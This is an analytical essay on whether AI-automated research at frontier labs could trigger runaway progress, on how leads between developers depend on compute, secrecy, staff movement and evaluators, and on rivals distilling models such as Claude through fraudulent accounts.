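Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. It assumes no gain as of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, because there was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which makes the whole product about 0.6.

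The 9% therefore rests on one company's survey of its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by less than fourfold, because research also depends on experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, research effort only doubled, a gain of about 4.4% per point.

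The amount of code that staff write gives another rough check. In July, METR (2026) derived a way to convert Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output into a gain in researchers' overall productivity. The two differ because researchers do more coding when AI makes it cheaper. METR's formulas are:

U = (w × g^(σ−1) + 1 − w)^(1/(σ−1))

8 = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the overall gain, g is the speedup in coding, w is the weight of coding in a researcher's work, and σ is how easily coding substitutes for other work. If w is one half, U is about 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and about 2.9 when σ is 2, so U hardly depends on σ. A gain of that size over 16 points is between 6% and 7% per point. The real figure may be lower still, because the eightfold rise is measured from 2024.

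All of these figures are averages since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably risen. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that each point must recently have been adding more than the one before. Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, three times what they reported in April. At 15% per point, a threefold rise takes about eight points, or about four if labour is only half of research effort. If Anthropic's internal models have gained fewer points than that since April, its recent gain per point is above the threshold.

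OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually expand a use of compute that fast unless they find it useful, so this suggests that research effort is responding more strongly to capability. But if research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

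### Why estimates of r give a different answer

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the essay's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that progress keeps accelerating on its own once AI does all of the research.

These estimates and the 9% figure describe different situations, so they don't contradict each other. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. The other two elasticities in the condition then multiply to 1, so the result depends only on r. At present, people do much of the work, so better AI raises research effort by less, and under the 9% estimate the other two elasticities multiply to about 0.6.

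Chan and colleagues call the assumption of proportional growth "potentially questionable" when better methods make models more capable rather than cheaper to run.

Cunningham and colleagues give figures that allow a rough check of this assumption. They cite research that implies one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more copies. At 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency, a 1% gain in efficiency is worth as much as 1 to 2% more researchers, so the assumption may be conservative. But these figures combine two older studies of different tasks, and they leave out experiments. If experiments made up half of research effort, the range would fall to 0.5 to 1%.

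Chan and colleagues average across the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With full automation and fixed compute, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

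A somewhat lower r reverses this. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values well below 1. At r = 0.73, with β unchanged, each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, although they would normally be expected to duplicate some of one another's work. Growth in compute over the same period may explain part of the effect attributed to researchers.

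### What could make r too high or too low

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This equals the doubling time of research inputs divided by the doubling time of efficiency.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how quickly AI efficiency doubles. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost efficiency of running them has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses a doubling time of six months for both.

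If the number of researchers doubles every nine months, which is within the range for leading companies, a six-month doubling time for efficiency gives r = 1.5. The eight-month figure gives 1.1, and the ends of its confidence interval give 1.8 and 0.6. Uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress alone therefore means that r could be above or below 1.

The number of researchers is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong. Papers are an imperfect record of who is doing the research, since a company with good methods may publish little about them.

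Past estimates have a further problem if many methods work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold when a company discovers it, but fourfold once the company trains with far more compute. A later estimate would count the fourfold gain as algorithmic progress, but if progress accelerated while compute stayed fixed, the company would get only the 1.1-fold gain.

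Davidson thinks the error is small for AI companies, because they probably compare their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model with the older methods, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold, but at the 2025 scale the new methods improve efficiency only 2.5-fold.

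This correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which is small for measuring past progress but can decide whether r is above or below 1. The same correction would reduce an r of 1.9 to about 1.4 and an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. However, Davidson's numbers are only illustrations, and his argument is about companies' own measurements rather than Ho and Whitfill's.

Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. Counting researchers also understates the value of more capable AI if one outstanding researcher can find things that no number of mediocre ones would.

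The model may also fail when progress is very fast. Economists have mostly tested it on fields where productivity grows a few per cent a year. When r is above 1, it predicts infinite progress in a finite time. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Extrapolating from the present pace

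Cotra's November 2026 essay starts from what is happening at Anthropic instead of estimating r. According to its subtitle, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation starts from Cotra's estimate that AI already makes the company's researchers about ten times as fast. It also assumes that better models will keep speeding them up by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the research.

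That assumption is demanding, because a developer needs a growing boost from AI just to stay at the new pace. Suppose a company's staff and experiment compute each used to triple every year, which kept its methods improving at a steady rate. For the methods to improve twice as fast, research effort has to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Experiment compute still triples, so if labour and experiments count equally, effective labour has to grow 27-fold a year. Staff numbers also still triple, so AI's boost to their productivity has to grow ninefold a year. If the boost grows more slowly, progress falls back towards its old pace.

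The self-reported boost rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in early November, a rate of somewhat under sevenfold a year. On these assumptions, that is not quite enough to sustain a doubled pace, let alone double it again. Two informal self-reports are too little evidence to settle the question, but they show that AI could be giving researchers a very large and rapidly growing boost without starting a runaway acceleration.

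*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) suggests that after a twofold speed-up this year, companies may soon see a fourfold one, then an eightfold one. This assumes that each speed-up helps enough to produce the next. The essay argues that there is no strong reason to expect AI research to stop speeding up, which is weaker support than evidence that it will continue to do so.

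Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is better evidence for Cotra's assumption, because METR had access to the company's data. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. METR also studied Anthropic before full automation, and new bottlenecks could appear once AI does more of the work.

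Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating the rise in the productivity gain per index point gives December 2027 if staff's own reports are accurate, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. Extrapolating the self-reported gains themselves gives mid-2028. They also cite a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year. Because that model assumes a software-driven runaway occurs, it is evidence about timing, not about whether the feedback is strong enough.

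The group's record shows how uncertain such forecasts are. The group estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even its most aggressive forecast.

### Why an acceleration might stall

AI may speed up only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training involves two processes and the total compute is the sum of what each one uses. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some methods also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, even a perfect rewrite could only double its speed.

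In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI will become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, which would make experiments much easier. But he doesn't think this will make models "dramatically different in nature", and he expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution. If he is right, a company could speed up quickly and still depend on people for the most important ideas.

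Experts who have studied the same evidence disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, an economist who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

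### Two developers with different amounts of compute

In this illustration, which is not a forecast, two developers share no ideas and AI does all of their research. One has five times the other's compute, and each developer's AI workforce equals its compute times its algorithmic efficiency. Both developers' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing. Neither developer runs short of experiments.

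If r is below 1, each developer's efficiency eventually settles into steady growth, in proportion to compute raised to the power r/(1−r). The leader's efficiency is then 5^(r/(1−r)) times the follower's. The follower reaches the leader's current efficiency once its own compute has grown fivefold, so it lags by ln 5 / ln 3.3 years, or about 16 months, whatever r is.

The last column shows what happens if the developers share all their methods immediately. The leader is then ahead only because it has more training compute, and the lag is the time the follower's effective compute takes to grow fivefold.

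| r | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's | Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag without sharing | Lag with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 1.5-fold | 16 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 3.3-fold | 16 months | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 125 times | 36-fold | 16 months | 4 months |

At r = 0.75, the leader's methods are 125 times as efficient as the follower's, compared with five times at r = 0.5. Yet the follower is no further behind in months, because its own methods also improve much faster. Stronger feedback can therefore widen the efficiency gap without lengthening the follower's lag in months.

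The ratios take time to develop. If the two developers start with the same methods, the follower is already in steady growth, and λ is 0.5, the leader's methods at r = 0.5 are about 2.4 times as efficient as the follower's after one year and 3.5 times after two. At r = 0.75, they are about 14 times as efficient after one year and 42 times after two. The 125-fold gap would take years to reach, and r might have changed by then.

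Full sharing of methods removes the efficiency gap at any r. It shortens the lag by a quarter at r = 0.25 and by three-quarters at r = 0.75, because methods contribute more of the progress when r is high. Strong feedback therefore makes secrecy more valuable to the leader and leaks more valuable to the follower.

If r is above 1 and compute is fixed, the model predicts that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date. A follower that starts with the same methods and a fifth of the compute takes 5^λ times as long to reach that point. If the leader takes 12 months, the follower takes about 27 months when λ is 0.5 and 60 months when λ is 1.

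In this case the lead grows both in efficiency and in months, as the strong form of the argument requires. But this result again assumes a fixed stock of chips. If both developers' compute instead grows 3.3-fold a year, with λ at 0.5 and the leader again taking twelve months, the follower takes 21 months rather than 27. The infinite growth is also impossible, so the leader's gain from arriving first depends on how far its methods can improve before they reach a limit. If that limit is low, the follower catches up in efficiency soon afterwards.

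### When revenue buys more chips

In the example, the leader always has five times as much compute, but a leader could increase that ratio by using its better models to earn more money and buy a larger share of the chips. This feedback is slower than an improvement in software because customers have to adopt the models and manufacturers have to build the chips.

Cunningham and colleagues describe it using a framework that Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). More capable AI produces more output, which for a single company means revenue. The revenue pays for data and chips. Some of the chips train larger models, while others run experiments and AI researchers that find better methods. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

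(feedback through methods) + (feedback through training compute and data) + (feedback through research compute) > 1

The effects add together, so feedback through methods that is too weak alone may be strong enough when combined with feedback through revenue. Under the 9% estimate, feedback through methods is about 0.6, so the other effects would have to contribute about 0.4 for the total to reach 1. As a rough illustration, suppose r is 1, experiments and AI researchers make up half of research effort, and data adds nothing. The total then reaches 1 if each extra point on the capabilities index raises revenue by about 4%. At that rate, revenue would less than double over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

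AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so it rose by more than this in the same period. But nobody knows how much of the growth came from better models rather than from more people learning to use AI. The calculation also assumes that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to revenue. Investors currently provide much of the money, based on what they expect the companies to earn later. A company could therefore get more chips before its models earn anything, or lose its funding even though its models are improving.

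Chips also depend on things a company can't speed up just by paying more. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI might eventually help with these constraints too. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found that if AI automated both software and hardware research quickly enough, an intelligence explosion could in principle happen even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

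A developer's lead over a competitor can reinforce itself even with r below 1, if the extra revenue from the lead makes the leader's compute grow faster than the follower's. If the leader used that revenue to go from five times the follower's compute to ten times, and the follower's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the lag would eventually rise from 16 months to 23 if the two didn't share methods. Sharing methods wouldn't take away the leader's chips, but a follower with equally good methods could offer better models and compete for the revenue that pays for those chips.

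## What changes when fewer people know a lab's methods

A follower can also get better methods by hiring people who already know them. Automated research might prevent this by leaving fewer such people to hire. The effect depends on how much knowledge employees take with them when they change companies today, and on how small the group of insiders would have to be before a company's secrets stopped leaking.

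### How quickly industrial secrets leak

Economists measured how quickly information leaked between companies long before modern AI. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

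If methods take a year to leak, faster progress widens the efficiency gap between leader and follower, even when secrecy doesn't improve. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples every year and the follower relies entirely on leaked methods. The leader's methods are then three times as efficient as the follower's. If the leader's pace doubles, its efficiency rises ninefold a year, and the same one-year delay leaves a ninefold gap.

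Ideas that companies publish seem to spread faster than ideas they build into products. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the spread of ideas through citations to scientific papers. The most common lag between firms averaged 3.3 years for science, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a citation appears only after the second firm has used the idea in its own work and written that up. AI research moves much faster, so the comparison between science and technology is more useful than the lags themselves.

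Neither study separates leaks through hiring from other leaks. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of knowledge and the mobility of engineers in regional networks*, come closer. They traced patent citations to important semiconductor innovations and followed patent holders as they moved between firms. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, knowledge spread mainly among nearby companies. Engineers in those regions tended to change employers often.

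Engineers who changed jobs may well have carried the knowledge, but regions where people often change jobs also have shared suppliers and plenty of informal conversation, which could have spread it too. These companies could also have read about the inventions in public patents without hiring anyone. If hiring still helped, it may matter more for AI training methods, which companies mostly keep secret.

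### California and non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California refuses to enforce nearly all of them, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco AI company on Friday and start at another on Monday.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer examined the effect in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers roughly 40% more often than the sample average. Rates in other Californian computer clusters were similar, which suggests state law plays a part. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

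Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed a broader law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change. Job moves fell by about 8% relative to states whose rules had not changed. They fell more among inventors with skills specific to their firm or a narrow technical field, which describes many AI researchers.

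Both studies measured job changes, so they don't show how much knowledge moved. They do suggest that the law affects how easily knowledge can spread this way, and automation doesn't change the law. The rules also vary with where an AI company is located. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year.

A researcher's knowledge becomes more outdated during a year away from the field when progress is fast. If efficiency triples every year, the methods they remember are a third as efficient as the newest ones when they return. At double that pace, they are a ninth as efficient. Faster research could therefore make hiring the leader's former researchers less useful to rivals, even if the leader's staff keeps growing.

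### Researchers who changed companies

Many researchers have moved between AI developers. In a June 2025 memo, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new AI lab at Meta and listed eleven recent hires, seven of whom had come from OpenAI. He described them by their past work, such as helping to create OpenAI's reasoning models. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired two researchers, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had co-founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

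Outsiders can see that companies were willing to pay for these hires, but can't tell whether a new hire brought general skill, a memory of what failed, or a specific training method. Lawsuits sometimes give more detail. In August 2025 xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI, and it later sued OpenAI as well. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Even if xAI's claims were true, copied files are a different kind of leak from knowledge in someone's head, and a company can guard against them in different ways.

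Hiring can also help the leader. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. If knowledge moved with these people, Anthropic gained more of it than it lost. A leader that can pay more, or that researchers would rather work for, may learn more from its rivals' former staff than its rivals learn from its former staff. If automation made human researchers less important, such a leader would lose some of this advantage.

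### Companies are still hiring

Staff at frontier developers grew about two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of research staff at about threefold. If a company's staff triples in a year while its models' rate of improvement doubles, it has 1.5 times as many people per unit of progress. So automation may not yet have reduced the number of people per discovery, and the total number of people has grown.

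Hiring also seems to have mattered in 2026. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speedup. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, but this one researcher's opinion still suggests that Anthropic's research staff was not shrinking.

Even up-to-date public headcounts would only partly show how many people know a lab's methods, because they include sales staff, lawyers and others who know little about training. Chan and colleagues propose researcher headcount as one measure of automation and think outsiders could begin estimating it from public sources. For leaks, the number of people who know each important method is more useful, and it depends on how a company divides up its information as well as on how many people it employs.

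Some evidence suggests that access to models is still broad. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day each became available to most employees. A company that gives new models to most of its staff isn't in the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, where only senior leaders have access to the best systems. But using a model doesn't reveal how the company trained it, so far fewer people may know the methods.

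Labs also still need people for the most valuable work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet produce major advances in the core parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life" and thought it might do so soon. For now, automation could be making each researcher more productive and so more worth hiring. Headcount might keep rising until AI can do the remaining work, then fall quickly.

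### How small the circle has to be

Cutting the number of people who know a method doesn't reduce leaks in proportion. Suppose each of them has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival in any year. If n people know the method and it stays valuable for T years, the chance that at least one of them takes it to a rival in time is:

1 − 0.9^(n × T)

| People who know the method | Valuable for one year | Valuable for six months |
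|---|---|---|
| 200 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |

If a lab cuts the number of people who know a method from 200 to 20, the method is still likely to leak. The risk falls a lot only when no more than a handful of people know it. Because the risk depends on the number of people who know the method (n) multiplied by the time for which it matters (T), halving either one helps equally.

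The 10% is an illustration, but a plausible one. SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's new hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. That works out to about 11% and 18% leaving each year, though many of them won't have gone to rivals.

The formula also assumes that departures are independent. Colleagues often leave together, which makes it less likely that anyone leaves in a given year but means a rival gains more when they do. The last few insiders may also not be as likely to leave as other staff, or may be more likely to. A company can give five people enough money and status to keep them, but a rival that knows who they are can concentrate its offers on them.

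### What the remaining insiders would know

After automation, someone who used to work on one part of a training run might direct AI systems working on all of it. If that person left for a rival, the rival would learn about more of the lab's methods from that one hire. A lab with a tenth of the staff could then lose as much knowledge as before, through fewer departures that each reveal more.

But these insiders could also know less about each method. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on research may lose their detailed understanding of systems and code. AI systems may also produce results that people struggle to understand, such as methods based on unfamiliar mathematics. A manager who has only read a summary can tell a new employer that a method works, but perhaps not how to reproduce it.

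A vague hint may be enough if the new employer has automated researchers too. Another researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. A rival with similar tools and enough compute for the experiments could test many variations of a hint and work out the missing details itself, so automation would make each leaked hint more valuable.

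A lab's methods could also leak through its research records. Human researchers never write down much of what they know. AI researchers leave extensive logs, which Chan and colleagues consider easier to audit than the equivalent human work. But the logs would also make it easier for a departing employee to learn what they needed. They could ask an AI system to summarise a year of failed experiments, which no human colleague could recall in full.

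A company can restrict access to those logs much more easily than it can restrict lunchtime conversation, and it can record who reads them. Written records therefore help secrecy if the company controls them well, but make a single failure much worse if it doesn't. A thief could also copy them without hiring any of the company's staff.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rare indication of what a developer thinks would help its rivals. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the purpose was to take out confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

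The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Little of this appears to explain how to reproduce the methods. A rival can't learn how to improve its own methods from an estimate of how quickly another company's are improving, but the estimate could help it decide where to look. If it learned that one stage of training had improved much faster than the others, it could move researchers and chips to that stage before it knew what Anthropic had done. With details of bottlenecks, it could avoid spending money on the wrong constraint.

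METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. For these, the existence or subject of a finding may itself be part of the secret. This fits the earlier cases in which rivals rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and o1 after learning that they were possible. If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, the company expects even fragments of information to produce spillovers.

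The redactions are weaker evidence of how large those spillovers would be. Anthropic loses very little by removing a paragraph, so it would make sense to do so even if the chance of helping a rival were small. Readers lose more, because they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes from METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Companies also have other reasons to hide such figures, including how investors, customers and regulators might interpret them.

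Anthropic let METR freely publish its highest-level findings on risk but withheld measurements that could help a competitor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic let this finding appear even though it could embarrass the company, which is some evidence that its stated reason for withholding the measurements was sincere.

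### Evaluators as insiders

Automation may reduce the number of employees who know a developer's methods, but outside evaluation adds people who know about them and work for someone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because compute and training information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access, and a team from METR has access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of information its internal risk teams have.

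The METR assessment shows how much a few outsiders can learn this way. The assessors spent only about half a person-year on it and never tried the unreleased models, yet Anthropic thought most of their best evidence could help other developers. A rival's spy wouldn't have had the company's cooperation, but a senior employee with access to the same records would have.

Evaluators can also know several competitors' secrets at once. METR and Redwood Research took part in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI to test how the company monitors its AI agents. METR may have learned little there about training methods. Still, hardly any OpenAI employee could legitimately see inside a competitor as well.

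METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it handles, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by codename. This limits what any one person could reveal. METR also needs this protection against outsiders. It had two notable security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

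These rules can't stop an evaluator from changing jobs. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a role at the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work to address the risk that a job offer would bias the assessment. If the same person had taken a job at another developer, they could have used what they remembered of Anthropic's methods there.

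Evaluators are a poor substitute for departing employees as a way to spread methods, because evaluators must keep secrets to keep their access. An employee who leaves for a rival loses access to the old company anyway, but an evaluator who leaks could cause their whole organisation to lose access to every developer. Evaluators are also far fewer than a developer's staff. But if a company cut its insiders to a few dozen, two or three evaluators would be a noticeable share of the people who knew its methods.

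## How ideas reach rivals without researchers moving

Rivals can gain a lot from an AI company's work without hiring any of its employees. They can train on its models' answers, see from its products what is possible, rent its models for their own research, or steal the models. They can also make the same discoveries independently. Automated research would make some of these routes easier and let the leader close others.

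### Training on a rival's answers

A developer that wants to distil a stronger model, the teacher, sends it a large number of questions and tasks and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. If the teacher gave answer y to question x, training lowers:

−log q(y | x)

Here q(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the same answer as the teacher. With enough varied examples, the student comes to resemble the teacher even on questions nobody asked the teacher.

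In the original form of distillation, a student model was trained on the probability a teacher model gave to every possible next word. Anson Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that training only on finished answers is, strictly speaking, a different technique. Customers usually see only the words the teacher produced, which carry less information than the probabilities, so they need more answers to train a student equally well.

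Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when rivals distil them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the tasks involved reasoning, coding or using software tools. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, and that Google described attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models.

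Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count, but allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company |
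| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu AI | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count, but allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, though they cover different periods and Anthropic may have got better at spotting the traffic. Outsiders can't check the counts. SCSP, an American think tank, shares Anthropic's concern but labels the company's earlier figures as unverified allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

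The US government has backed the accusations. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three American security agencies published a joint advisory in September listing the models each company targeted. The agencies may have their own evidence, or they may have relied heavily on what American developers told them.

China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. Alibaba had not responded to questions about an earlier accusation when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime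 research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. But Anthropic also says distillation is legitimate in itself, so the issue is whether these companies used fake accounts to do it on a large scale.

The accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model has weaker support than the others. The White House official Michael Kratsios made it in July, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for it, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had collected answers mostly from Claude Opus, a less capable line than Fable. Moonshot could have both distilled Claude and invented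 methods of its own, and benchmark scores can't show how much each contributed.

### How much compute distillation saves

Ho's guess that distillation saves severalfold in compute rests on a few comparisons whose results vary widely. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen models. On a test of graduate-level science, the distilled models needed several times less initial training than ordinary models with the same scores. On a mathematics test, they needed orders of magnitude less. Ho suspects that the savings depend on the test.

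His other examples cover more tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Other parts of its training may have helped, so he treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. People also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini probably had several times fewer parameters. These savings in data and parameters don't convert directly into savings in compute.

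Collecting enough answers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 4 billion tokens. If MiniMax's alleged exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, 10 million of them would contain 100 billion. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million would contain about 1.5 trillion, though much of that traffic probably never became training data. Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

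The student's size matters more. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. So a follower still needs enough chips to train and run a fairly large model. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts.

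Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four, leaving a 2.5-fold gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the follower's lag falls from twelve months to about five. But this works only if the follower can query the leader's best model. If the leader uses each model in-house for six months before releasing it, distillation alone can't cut the lag below six months plus the time it takes to train the follower's model.

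### Copying an ability without the method behind it

A company that distils Claude's coding ability learns what Claude's code looks like, but not what data Anthropic used, which training tasks worked, or how Anthropic designed the model. When the next Claude comes out, the company has to distil again. If it had learned Anthropic's methods, it could use them in every later model and try to improve on them.

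This limits how much a follower can gain from distillation. Ho adds that reasoning models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. A follower has to build the tasks and automatic checks for that training, because the teacher model's answers can't fully replace them.

Followers can also use the teacher model to build training tasks, graders and environments. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for the reinforcement learning of its own model. In its September report, Anthropic accused Zhipu of using Claude to write training tasks, solutions and tests, and Alibaba of using it to develop reinforcement learning environments. If the accusations are true, these companies got skilled labour from Claude as well as examples to imitate. They still wouldn't have learned how Anthropic trains its models,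 but they would have needed less work from their own researchers to develop an alternative.

Automated research makes the distinction between abilities and methods less useful. If a follower copies the leader's skill at AI research into its own model, that model can look for methods itself. The follower would then have as many AI researchers as its chips could run, even if it never learned how the leader created the first one. A leader with five times the chips would still have more researchers and run more experiments, but each of its researchers would be no better than the follower's until the leader improved its model again.

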